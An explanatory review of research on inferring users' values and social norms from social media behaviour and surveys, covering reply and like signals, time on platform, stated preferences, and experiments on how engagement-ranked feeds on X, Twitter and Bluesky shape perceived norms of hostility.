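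The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. The values the ranking promoted, however, correlated negatively with users' values (−0.15). The ranking favored posts about tradition, obeying rules and keeping society secure, and demoted posts about caring and dependability. An earlier audit of Twitter, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, also found that the ranking matched people's behavior better than their stated preferences.

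| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the feed promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values the feed promoted, in a second study | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The feed was clearly misaligned with Democrats' values in both studies, while for Republicans the correlation stayed close to zero and changed sign between studies. Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs. Replies made up only 6.8% of reactions, yet X has at times weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a like. If a user argues with a post, the ranking may show them more posts like it, and they may argue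 with those too.

The study's evidence for this loop is thin. The data on personal reactions cover 961 reactions by 149 people, only about 65 of them replies, and Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism causally. The feed may simply promote what is popular across X. The posts that drew the most likes, reposts and replies overall fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats', so ranking by popularity could produce a similar gap even without angry replies from Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the finding by reporting that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, because likes and reposts, which are much more common than replies, showed the opposite.

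X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, offers better support for the loop in comments that appear in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that the system's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in people's feeds, because angry replies led to more of it. In July 2026 X began giving a predicted reply 15 times as much weight if a friend wrote the post, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If so, a reply to a friend is evidence of something quite different from a reply to a stranger.

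### How much one reaction should change the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a user valued a post, given how they reacted to it:

$$P(\text{valued} \mid \text{reaction}) = \frac{P(\text{reaction} \mid \text{valued}) \times P(\text{valued})}{P(\text{reaction})}$$

Suppose a user values 700 of the 1,000 posts in their feed. They reply to 2% of the posts they value (14 posts) and 6% of the rest (18 posts). They value 14 of the 32 posts they reply to, so a reply lowers the chance that they value a post from 70% to 44%. They click "like" on 10% of the posts they value (70 posts) and 1% of the rest (3 posts), so a like raises the chance from 70% to 96% (70 of 73). Scrolling past without a like lowers it only to 68%, because this user leaves most posts unliked, including most of the ones they value.

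The chance that a user valued a post they reacted to also depends on the share of posts in the feed that they value. In an angrier feed where the user valued only 40% of posts, that chance would be 18% after a reply and 87% after a like. So when a platform changes its ranking, it also changes what can be inferred from the same reaction.

People can also value a post without approving of what it shows. Someone may like a video of a politician insulting a nurse because they are glad that someone exposed it. The developers of the moderation tool would need to know whether a post insults someone or reports an insult before they could learn anything about norms from the likes.

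Reaction rates also vary between people. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Mineiro and colleagues, 2022) cites research on online news in which people clicked on articles they strongly disliked 15% of the time. Suppose a second user replies mostly to friends, and replies to 6% of the posts they value and 1% of the others. A reply from this user raises the chance that they value the post from 70% to 93%. A learner that averaged the two users' rates would get 4% and 3.5%, and would estimate that a reply raises the chance from 70% to 73%, which is badly wrong for both users.

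Maghakian and colleagues try to learn how each user signals satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction. Their method looks for reactions that depend strongly on which post the user saw, since an indifferent user would react in much the same way to any post. Such a reaction could signal either satisfaction or dissatisfaction, so the method also needs at least one signal that is definitely negative. An earlier version, which assumed users were either satisfied or unsatisfied, sometimes ended up maximizing clearly negative reactions. The newer version assumes that each user expresses the same feeling in the same way for every post, which isn't true of someone who replies to friends with jokes and to strangers with abuse.

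### When longer visits mean less benefit

Time on the platform can also be misleading evidence of approval, even though people can leave whenever they like. In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post grips the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

Let v be the average value of a post to the reflective self, and W the value of spending the same time on something else. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. A post grips the impulsive self with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness".

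A visit then has two phases. At first the reflective self wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net benefit of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self may keep scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of these costs the user W, because they gain nothing and could have been doing something else. This gives:

$$\text{posts viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

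$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the user wants to see 10 posts on average, and a more moreish feed has these effects:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

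A platform that tracked only the length of visits would see that measure improve steadily until the user suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the level that maximizes viewing leaves the user with no benefit. The platform also can't tell from the length of a visit which self kept the user there. A feed with p = 0 that kept the reflective self interested for 14 posts would produce visits as long as those in the third row, but with a net benefit of 14 instead of 6.

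More viewing is not always bad for users. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the feed that maximizes viewing can be worse than the most beneficial feed in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer with less valuable posts, such as a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. If no posts are very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximizing viewing comes close to maximizing benefit.

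A platform can test which kind of feed it has by asking users how many posts they want to see. If they want 10 on average and view 14, the excess is 4, and solving p/(1 − p) = 4 gives p = 0.8. The platform could also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. People who are still interested will carry on, but those scrolling on impulse may leave, so many departures suggest a moreish feed. Longer visits by a shrinking number of users suggest the same.

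The model assumes that what the reflective self wants is what the person really wants, a normative assumption that the data could not establish. It also assumes that the reflective self decides whether to open the app and correctly predicts how the visit will go. This second assumption fails for someone who opens the app without thinking whenever they wait in line. They could keep visiting even though the visits leave them worse off overall, and the platform would see long visits by a loyal user.

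### Anchoring on "See less often"

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) used one reaction whose meaning seemed clear to interpret the others. Twitter let people click "See less often" on a post. They assumed that nobody would click this on a post they valued, and used these clicks as an "anchor".

As a simplified example, suppose people choose "See less often" for 4% of the posts they don't value and for none of the posts they do. If they choose it for 1.4% of the posts they clicked on, they didn't value about 35% of those posts (1.4 / 4) and valued the other 65%. If they choose it for only 0.28% of the posts they replied to, they valued about 93% of those. The learner gets these figures without asking anyone which posts they valued.

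The "See less often" rates in this example are hypothetical, but the results match those from real data. Milli and colleagues used three days of data on how millions of people reacted to Twitter's recommended notifications. They assumed a 50% chance that a user valued a post, and found that a click raised that chance to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%.

The full method also requires a diagram of which behaviors depend on which others, and the results are sensitive to it. People were more likely to choose "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they wanted to know what it was first. When the diagram left out this link, a click seemed to lower the chance that the user valued the notification to 32%, and a reply raised it only to 57%. Milli and colleagues added the link and judged the new results by whether they looked reasonable, such as whether reposting was stronger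 evidence of value than watching a video. This is a weak test, because they had already changed the diagram to get rid of results that looked wrong. One step also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen.

The 93% for replies seems to contradict Epstein and colleagues because the two studies disagree about whether a reply counts for a post or against it. Both studies found replies to be weaker evidence of value than reposts. Milli and colleagues also found replies to be stronger evidence than clicks, a comparison that Epstein and colleagues did not report.

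Some of that disagreement may come from the setting. The notifications included announcements that a particular person had just tweeted after a long silence, and people probably respond more warmly to those than to a stranger's political post. The studies also measured different things. Someone who enjoys arguing may want to see many posts that offend their principles. In the notification study, that person would count as valuing those posts, even though the posts conflict with the values they report in a survey.

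Third, the anchor may fail for angry replies. The method assumes that people who open a post and don't value it are equally likely to choose "See less often" whether or not they reply. But someone who replies angrily may want to see what the other person says next. Suppose half of all replies are angry, and angry repliers choose "See less often" only 0.5% of the time instead of 4%. The rate among all replies would be 0.25%, so the learner would estimate that people valued 94% of the posts they replied to, instead of the true 50%.

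Neither study can establish how often this happens, so a developer should estimate replies to friends and to strangers separately and check the anchor by asking people why they clicked. Milli and colleagues recommend this kind of user research. They rejected likes as an anchor because people also like posts to bookmark them or to stop a conversation. "See less often" has another drawback for inferring a norm about insults, since people presumably use it on posts that bore them as well as posts they find unacceptable. Abuse reports would be a closer measure of disapproval, though some people may report a post merely because they disagree with it.

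### Whether people come back

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer value from when users return. Their idea is that an impulsive visit may draw someone back soon afterwards, but only a worthwhile visit has a lasting effect. In their model, every visit gives the user's rate of future visits two boosts, which both fade:

$$\text{visit rate} = \text{base rate} + \sum_{\text{past visits}} \left( a_1 \beta_1 e^{-\beta_1 t} + a_2 \beta_2 e^{-\beta_2 t} \right)$$

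Here t is the time since the past visit. That visit directly triggers a₁ extra visits through impulse and a₂ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. β₁ and β₂ set how fast these two boosts fade, and the impulsive one fades faster. Most of the paper's simulations used β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. If t is in days, the impulsive boost halves about every 4 hours and the useful one about every 17 hours.

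The learner compares when people return after seeing different kinds of content. If people who read celebrity gossip tend to return the same evening and then lose interest, gossip gets a high a₁. If people who watch a cooking lesson are still more likely than usual to return two days later, cooking lessons get a high a₂. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a learner with enough data can separate the two effects if the boosts fade at different speeds, the user has seen varied content, and what the platform shows does not depend on when the user visited before.

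Real platforms would struggle to meet these conditions. Feeds often respond to earlier visits, for instance by showing highlights to someone who has been away. When both boosts faded at the same speed in the simulations, the estimates of what the user found useful had very large errors. All the tests used simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. The test of fading speeds used about a million visits by a single user, and someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but a platform would have to know which users are similar.

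The basic idea has some experimental support. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to give in to the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt no better off and were less inclined to use the service again. That last finding is about what people intend, and they may return anyway.

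Habit is the clearest case where the method fails, and Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not model long-term addictive behavior. Someone who checks a forum every morning regardless of what they saw the day before barely distorts the estimates, because their habit only raises the base rate of visits. But if months of posts that were hard to stop reading created the habit, the effect of those posts fades slowly, and the model counts slow-fading effects as usefulness. Arguments could cause the same error, since a member who insults somebody on Monday may come back on Tuesday and Wednesday to read the replies, and the model would count those visits as evidence that the argument was useful.

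Even when people return to a site because they value it, their visits are weak evidence of approval. A patient may put up with constant insults on a forum because it is the only place to ask about a rare disease.

### Reactions to what the feed offered

People can react only to posts they have seen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when a learner is wrong about the options someone had. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper packet that contained more. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

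The same mistake can turn a preference for civility into a preference for mockery. Suppose a feed shows a user one mocking post and one cruel post. The user would have preferred a civil post to either, but likes the mocking one because it is the milder of the two. What the learner infers depends on what it assumes the user saw:

| Assumed options | Inference from the like |
|---|---|
| Mocking and cruel (correct) | The user prefers mockery to cruelty |
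| Civil, mocking and cruel | The user prefers mockery to both |
| Civil and mocking | The user prefers mockery to civility |

The last row is the worst case that Freedman and colleagues identify. The user chose the best option available, but it was the worst of the options the learner thought were available, so the learner inferred the opposite of the truth. In simulations where people crossed grids containing lava, the type of mistake that makes this possible reduced the reward by an average of 2.06 points, while no other type reduced it by more than 0.23 on average. A few large losses account for most of that 2.06-point average, including one of 24.7 points. The median loss was zero for every type, because the robot usually ended up with an equally good route.

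Freedman and colleagues suggest that a learner that doesn't know which options a person had should assume too many rather than too few. In the feed example, the learner that assumed all three posts were available was right about cruelty but wrong about civility. A platform can avoid this guesswork by logging which posts it showed to whom. Suppose a user liked 40 hostile posts and 10 civil ones, and their feed contained 1,000 hostile posts and 100 civil ones. They liked 4% of the hostile posts and 10% of the civil ones, so the raw count of likes would wrongly suggest that they prefer hostile posts.

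A log of what appeared on the screen doesn't show what the user noticed. Recording how long each post stayed in view would help. But if a user's feed has never contained a civil discussion of some topic, no record of their reactions can show whether they would have preferred one. To find out, the platform would have to show them some civil discussions or ask them what they prefer.

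## Using what people say they value

Asking people can reveal what their behavior doesn't, such as whether a reply meant approval and what they think of posts the feed never showed them. Platforms already survey people about single posts and about their whole experience. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives the example of YouTube asking people whether their homepage had too many "clickbait" videos that day. Controls such as a "show less" button or a slider also let users state a preference. But people's answers also contain errors, and what someone wants to see is not always what they think others ought to write.

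### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's ranking algorithm by comparing the posts it selected with what users said they wanted. They published the results in 2025 as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten posts of the ranked feed, which the user's browser saved without displaying, and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each post, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter. If a post was political, they also said whether it expressed hostility towards the other political side, which the researchers call out-group animosity.

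| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 SD |
| Anger that authors expressed, political posts only | +0.75 SD |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such posts | +0.06 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 SD |

Standard deviation (SD) here measures how much the newest-first feeds varied between participants. The rise in anger is about a fifth of a step on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". For animosity, about 12% of ranked posts attacked the other side, compared with 8.5% of the newest posts.

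Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A learner that judged by time spent would infer that users preferred that feed, but participants' answers support only a slight preference for it overall and the opposite preference for political posts. Even for the political posts that the ranking chose, participants said yes far more often than no. If "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, the average answer for political posts fell by only about 0.06, from roughly 0.58.

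The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The newest-first feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. Both feeds may therefore reflect some of the ranking's influence.

### A feed ranked by stated preference

The researchers then simulated a feed based on people's answers. They kept the ten posts that each participant most wanted to see out of the 20 or so they had rated, breaking ties at random. Out-group animosity was 0.05 SD higher in this feed than in the newest-first feed, compared with 0.24 SD higher in Twitter's feed.

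However, almost all of that improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opposing side made up 34% of political posts in Twitter's feed and 33% in the new feed. The new feed also had the largest share of political posts from the reader's own side. A learner that treated "I want to see this" as approval could infer that each side approves of attacking the other. If it then combined the two groups, it might conclude that everyone accepts political attacks, although neither side wanted to see attacks on itself.

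Milli, Carroll and colleagues contrast their audit's result with research on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more of their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. They suggest that people may favor their own political side deliberately, in which case asking them to think first would not remove the bias.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also tests a variant, described in its supplement, that subtracts half a point from any post expressing out-group animosity. Since the three possible answers are a whole point apart, the penalty only breaks ties and never moves a post that someone wanted below one they felt indifferent about. Even so, it cut the share of political posts attacking the reader's opponents to 17%, and the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well.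 Many participants had evidently said yes to both hostile and civil posts, so the feed could drop the hostile ones without going against anyone's answers.

The researchers chose to penalize animosity, and participants' answers gave no evidence for or against that choice. Nobody used either simulated feed, and about half of the posts the feeds could draw from came from Twitter's ranking. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if more had been available.

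### Letting people choose the values

Instead of judging posts one at a time, users can say which values they want a feed to promote. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this with the 19 basic values from Schwartz's scheme. A language model scored how strongly each post expressed each value, from 0 to 6, and each user gave every value a weight from −1 to 1:

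$$\text{score of a post} = \sum_{\text{values}} \text{user's weight} \times \text{strength in the post}$$

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3 points.

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one in X's order, and had to identify the one ranked by their value. They were right in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more than one did so 61.5% of the time.

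Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). The order of the resulting feeds was almost unrelated to X's order, with a rank correlation of 0.06. A random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so this figure alone doesn't show that X's ranking works against people's values.

These experiments show that people can steer a feed in a direction they recognize. They are less useful for inferring norms. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that Schwartz's values apply across situations, whereas norms tend to depend on context. Someone who gives tolerance a high weight may still think that a racist remark deserves a harsh reply. The scheme's closest value to a norm against insults is avoiding upsetting or harming other people. Participants recognized this value least often, picking the right feed in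 47.1% of trials, no better than guessing, though there were only 17 such trials.

Interviewing people about their values may work better than having them set sliders, because an interviewer can ask when a value applies. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), feeds based on interviews contained over a third less content participants disliked than the baseline, and matched their preferences better than feeds based on structured settings they entered themselves.

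### Designing a feed for someone else

People may want different content in a feed when it isn't theirs. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight posts and react naturally. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. The researchers interviewed 20 participants who had engaged with low-quality news but given that kind of post at most one coin. Each interviewee chose a fictional user, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative, and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts.

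The feeds they built ranked more trustworthy sources at the top than an engagement-ranked feed did, with a similar mix of political sides. In the Twitter audit, by contrast, ranking by stated preferences had reduced the posts users saw from the other side. One self-described liberal refused to drop posts merely because they came from conservative outlets. The same participant showed a hesitation that a log of likes would not record, over a post that was accurate but might stir up hostility between the parties.

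This is encouraging for the idea of asking people what others should see, but the study didn't test that idea. Nobody built a feed for themselves for comparison, and every interviewee had already shown a gap between words and behavior. The instructions were also ambiguous. Two of the 20 interviewees took a social media company's perspective and chose posts that would keep people on the site. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so their feed ended up much like the engagement feed. Developers who want to know what people value should therefore avoid making them judge facts they can't check.

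### Showing a normative score beside the likes

A platform could also display a judgment of each comment's quality next to its popularity. Wu and Zhao (2025), in *Beyond Likes*, asked 496 Americans which of four real Reddit comments they would most like to post in a discussion. Two were popular but had low "expert" scores, and the other two were unpopular but had high ones. A language model assigned these scores using ideas from positive psychology, such as kindness and constructive engagement.

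| Scores that participants saw | Share who chose a comment with the better expert score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.2% |
| Popularity only | 50.9% |
| Expert score only | 83.5% |
| Both | 68.5% |

Adding the expert score to the popularity score raised the share by nearly 18 percentage points. But the share with both scores was statistically indistinguishable from the share with neither, so hiding the popularity scores would have worked about as well.

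The first row gives a learner the best evidence of what participants themselves preferred. The 83.5% partly reflects deference to an expert whose identity and reasoning they didn't know. If a platform displayed such a score and then inferred people's norms from their choices, it would partly be measuring the influence of its own language model. It could instead base the score on members' judgments of what is acceptable, but it would still have to collect those judgments before showing anyone the score.

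### Errors in what people say

**People flatter themselves.** Someone who enjoys online fights may tell a researcher that they prefer civil debate. Asking people to divide coins among the things they value helps a little, because giving more to one leaves less for the others. Developers can also use a method called randomized response. Each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes, about 50 percentage points come from heads, and the other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true figure is about 20%. A "yes" doesn't reveal anyone's true answer, because the coin may have landed heads. In this example, the method needs about six times as many respondents as asking directly to get the same precision.

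People's tendency to give answers that make them look good is less of a problem when the goal is to infer a norm. Someone who pretends to dislike insults probably believes that others disapprove of insults, and that belief is evidence about the norm. The evidence is weak, since people misjudge each other's opinions and may be trying to please the researcher rather than other forum members.

**Answers depend on wording.** According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, several platforms found that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term user retention for some question wordings but not others. "Do you want to see posts like this?" is also ambiguous, because a user who answers no may object to the post's topic, author or tone. Developers should test different wordings on randomly chosen groups and treat the norm as unsettled if the majority answer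 changes with the wording.

**Few people respond.** Suppose a forum invites 1,000 regular and 1,000 occasional visitors to a survey. A hundred regulars answer, and 50 of them accept insults. Only 20 occasional visitors answer, and 2 of them accept insults. The raw figure is 43% (52 of 120). Weighting each regular's answer by 10 and each occasional visitor's by 50 makes the two groups count equally and gives 30%. But this weighting can't correct the result if regulars who accept insults are more likely to answer than regulars who don't. To check for this, the forum could pay a random sample of nonrespondents to take the survey.

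**Personal wants are not norms.** The Twitter audit surveyed people about what they wanted to see. In other research it cites, American adults said that platforms should not amplify divisive or hostile content. People may well want to see content that they think platforms should not amplify. For the moderation tool, the better question is "Is it acceptable to write this to another member?", shown with enough of the thread to tell an insult from a joke between friends. A second question, about what most members would answer, would show whether people misjudge one another's views.

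Even when people judge what is acceptable, they may favor their own side. Developers can test for this by showing people the same insult, aimed at a randomly chosen side. Suppose 70% accept it when it targets their opponents and 20% when it targets their allies, so that the average of 45% describes neither view. The developers should then ask people which single rule they would accept for both sides, since a moderation tool would have to apply one.

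### Combining a small survey with a large log

Surveys cover few posts, while logs cover nearly all of them. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses both. During randomly chosen sessions, Facebook asks viewers how well a video matches their interests, and it weights the answers to correct for who was sampled and who replied. A small model then learns to predict the answers from the main system's existing predictions of behavior. According to the survey, Facebook's earlier rules were right about 48.3% of the videos they identified as matching someone's interests, and the new model was right about 63.2%. In a test on over 10 million users, low ratings fell by 6.84%.

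Meta asked about interests, but the same design could work for norms. The survey answers supply the sign that behavior can't. If members tend to judge heavily replied-to comments unacceptable, the model learns to count replies against a comment, which would help with the ambiguity that Epstein and colleagues found in replies. For the moderation tool, the developers could proceed as follows:

1. Write a question about the norm they want, and test several wordings.
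2. Choose members at random, including those who never post, and comments at random from the complete log. Include extra borderline comments if necessary, and record each comment's chance of selection.
3. Weight the answers for unequal chances of selection and response.
4. Train a model on most of the answers to predict members' judgments from the text of a comment and the reactions to it. Set the remaining answers aside.
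5. Apply the model to every comment, and use the answers set aside to correct its average:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction for all comments} + \text{average of (answer} - \text{prediction) for the answers set aside}$$

Suppose the log contains a million hostile comments, and the model predicts that members would find 26% of them acceptable. The developers have set aside 400 members' answers about randomly chosen hostile comments. Members found the comment acceptable in 20% of these answers, but the model predicted 25%. Subtracting this difference of 5 percentage points from 26% gives a corrected estimate of 21%.

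The 400 answers alone would have given an estimate of 20%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the model predicts well enough that the differences between answers and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the answers themselves, the margin shrinks to about 3 points. The developers would have needed about 711 answers to get that margin from the survey alone. If the model predicts poorly, it would barely narrow the margin or even widen it, and the developers should use only the survey.

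The correction fixes the average prediction but not the predictions for individual comments. A model could be right on average while being too harsh on one group's slang and too lenient on another's insults. Before the tool acts on single comments, the developers should compare answers with predictions for each group and topic, and collect more answers where there are too few for a reliable comparison.

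When the survey and the behavior disagree about whether members approve of something, developers should go by the survey, provided that the result holds under different wordings and that the people who didn't answer couldn't reverse it. If 80% of those invited answer and 20% of the respondents accept insults, at most 36% of everyone invited accepts them. If only half answer, that share could be as high as 60%, and the developers need more answers before they can rely on the survey.

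For a descriptive norm, the log should usually take priority over what people say, because people can forget or overlook their own insults. Sometimes both sources are right, as when members click on every fight but sincerely believe that nobody should start one.

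## Allowing for norms that change with the feed

The corrections so far treat a norm as fixed, with the platform only hiding or distorting it. But the people who hold the norm also read the feed. If they adjust to what seems normal there, the feed changes the norm that a developer is trying to measure. Even a perfect survey would then record opinions that the ranking had helped to form.

### How the loop could work

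Suppose that 10% of a forum's posts would be hostile if members paid no attention to one another. In practice, members give some weight, w, to what they see in the feed:

$$h_{\text{next month}} = (1-w)\,h_0 + w\,s$$

Here h is the hostile share of posts, h₀ is the 10%, and s is the hostile share of what members see this month. Let w = 0.3, and let the feed show each hostile post to twice as many readers as each civil one. At the start, 10% of posts are hostile, but they make up 18% of what members see. The next month 12.5% of posts are hostile, which makes the feed more hostile too, and the hostile share of posts eventually settles at 14.7%. A learner that corrects perfectly for the ranking will find the 14.7%, which is right about how members behave now, but the share would have stayed at 10% if the feed had shown all posts equally.

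The weight could also be zero, in which case there is no loop, or negative, if seeing hostility makes people less inclined to it. With w = −0.1, the hostile share would settle at 9.3%.

To show that such a loop operates on a real platform, researchers would need evidence for four separate links:

| Link | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Ranking changes what people see | Random assignment to feeds, with a record of what each feed contained |
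| People infer norms from what they see | Different beliefs about others in different feeds, compared with a separate measure of what others do and think |
| People adjust to the norm they infer | A change in their own views or conduct when researchers change only their belief about others |
| The adjustment changes what others see | Random assignment of whole communities, so that members read each other's altered posts |

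The audits of Twitter and X already support the first link. The other three are harder to test.

### Learning norms from a simulated feed

William Brady's research group found in earlier experiments that likes can teach people to express outrage. It has since tested the second link on a simulated platform. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four preregistered studies with 7,295 participants. The studies used political posts that favor the reader's own group, moralize or express emotion, which the group calls IME content (now usually short for "intergroup, moral and emotional"). Engagement-based ranking put more of this content in feeds, and participants then overestimated how normal it was to post it. Those who overestimated the norm also intended to post more of this content themselves.

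That last result is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers randomly assigned the feeds but not the beliefs, so some other effect of the feed could have changed both beliefs and intentions. A referee raised this objection to a similar analysis the group had planned for a later experiment. People also don't always post what they say they intend to.

The studies also tested a bridging algorithm, which promotes posts that appeal to people on opposing sides. It reduced IME content, but participants then underestimated how normal some kinds of it were. A feed designed to be less divisive can therefore mislead people in the other direction, so its developer can't assume that users have an accurate view of one another.

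### The Bluesky experiment

The group then moved to a real social network. Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 active American users of Bluesky who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three feeds, chosen at random. Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds, so the researchers could write the ranking rules themselves:

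- The engagement feed favored posts that were popular across Bluesky or resembled posts the user had engaged with before.
- The reverse-chronological feed showed recent posts sampled from Bluesky as a whole.
- The "diversified extremity" feed reordered the political posts in the engagement feed. It demoted toxic posts and accounts that posted more than five times a day, and promoted constructive posts.

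Participants had to log in twice a day and answer a survey every week. Of the 1,834 who ever opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study.

The engagement feed contained 5.1% more IME content than the reverse-chronological feed before the election and 23.1% more afterwards, according to a summary of the article on the researcher Fabio Giglietto's website. Toxic content rose by 13–17%, and moral outrage by 79% after the election. According to the supplement, posts from accounts the user didn't follow were consistently more toxic than posts from accounts they did.

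Participants estimated what percentage of Bluesky's content was toxic and political, and the researchers compared the answers with a large sample of all posts. Users of the reverse-chronological feed overestimated toxicity by about 33 percentage points. Users of the engagement feed, who saw more toxic posts, overestimated it by about 29 points before the election, and after it the two groups hardly differed. The pre-election difference is the opposite of what the simulated studies would predict.

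The wording of the question may be partly responsible. The researchers reworded their questions at a referee's suggestion to ask about Bluesky as a whole, so that participants wouldn't just describe their own feeds. But the labels at both ends of the answer scale for toxic content still referred to what "I see", so some participants may have answered about their own feeds.

Published accounts differ on whether users of the engagement feed overestimated or underestimated others' tolerance of toxic posts. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* quotes Brady as saying that these users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which means they thought others were more tolerant than they really were. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, they thought others were less tolerant.

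The article's supplement confirms the summary. Before the election, engagement-feed users rated other people's acceptance of toxic political posts 5.2 points lower than reverse-chronological users did, on a scale from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). After the election, the difference was 4.8 points. The researchers compared these ratings with what participants themselves found appropriate. In a model that adjusts for how often people logged in, reverse-chronological users overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Engagement-feed users underestimated it by about 3 points, and diversified-feed users were almost exactly right.

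Engagement users' own judgments of toxic posts were also about 4 points stricter than those of reverse-chronological users, both before and after the election. (One passage of the supplement swaps the labels of the two questions, but both answers moved in the same direction by similar amounts.) This may be the most important result for anyone trying to infer a norm, because the feed seems to have changed the prescriptive norm itself as well as beliefs about it.

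Before the experiment began, a referee warned that a feed might change the norm itself, according to the article's peer review file. If a feed makes people stricter and they correctly notice that others have become stricter too, they have not misperceived the norm. The researchers appear to have measured all three groups against one standard, since the engagement feed's effect on accuracy (5.2 points) is almost the same as its effect on the raw ratings. If the engagement group were instead measured against the changed opinions of people with the same feed, the difference would be only about 1 point. The larger figure is still right for this experiment, because most Bluesky users never saw the engagement feed. If a platform gave everyone that feed, most of the apparent error could disappear because the norm would have changed.

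Nobody knows why seeing more toxic posts would make people less tolerant of them. People may have grown tired of the hostility and assumed that others felt the same. Whatever the reason, a learner that inferred growing tolerance from the extra toxic posts in the engagement feed would have got the direction of the change wrong.

The feeds had no significant effect on whether participants liked, shared or wrote IME or toxic content, but the data ruled out only very large changes. For most kinds of content, the data are consistent with engagement falling by up to half or nearly doubling.

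Toxic engagement was especially hard to study because so few people took part in it. According to the summary, only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with toxic content, and the top 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. With 1,475 participants, that top 5% is roughly 25 people per feed. If chance put a few more of them in one group than another, it could easily hide a real effect or create a false one. In one model in the supplement, toxic engagement was slightly lower under the engagement feed, but according to the supplement, the standard models were unreliable for such rare events. The experiment therefore does not establish whether the third link holds.

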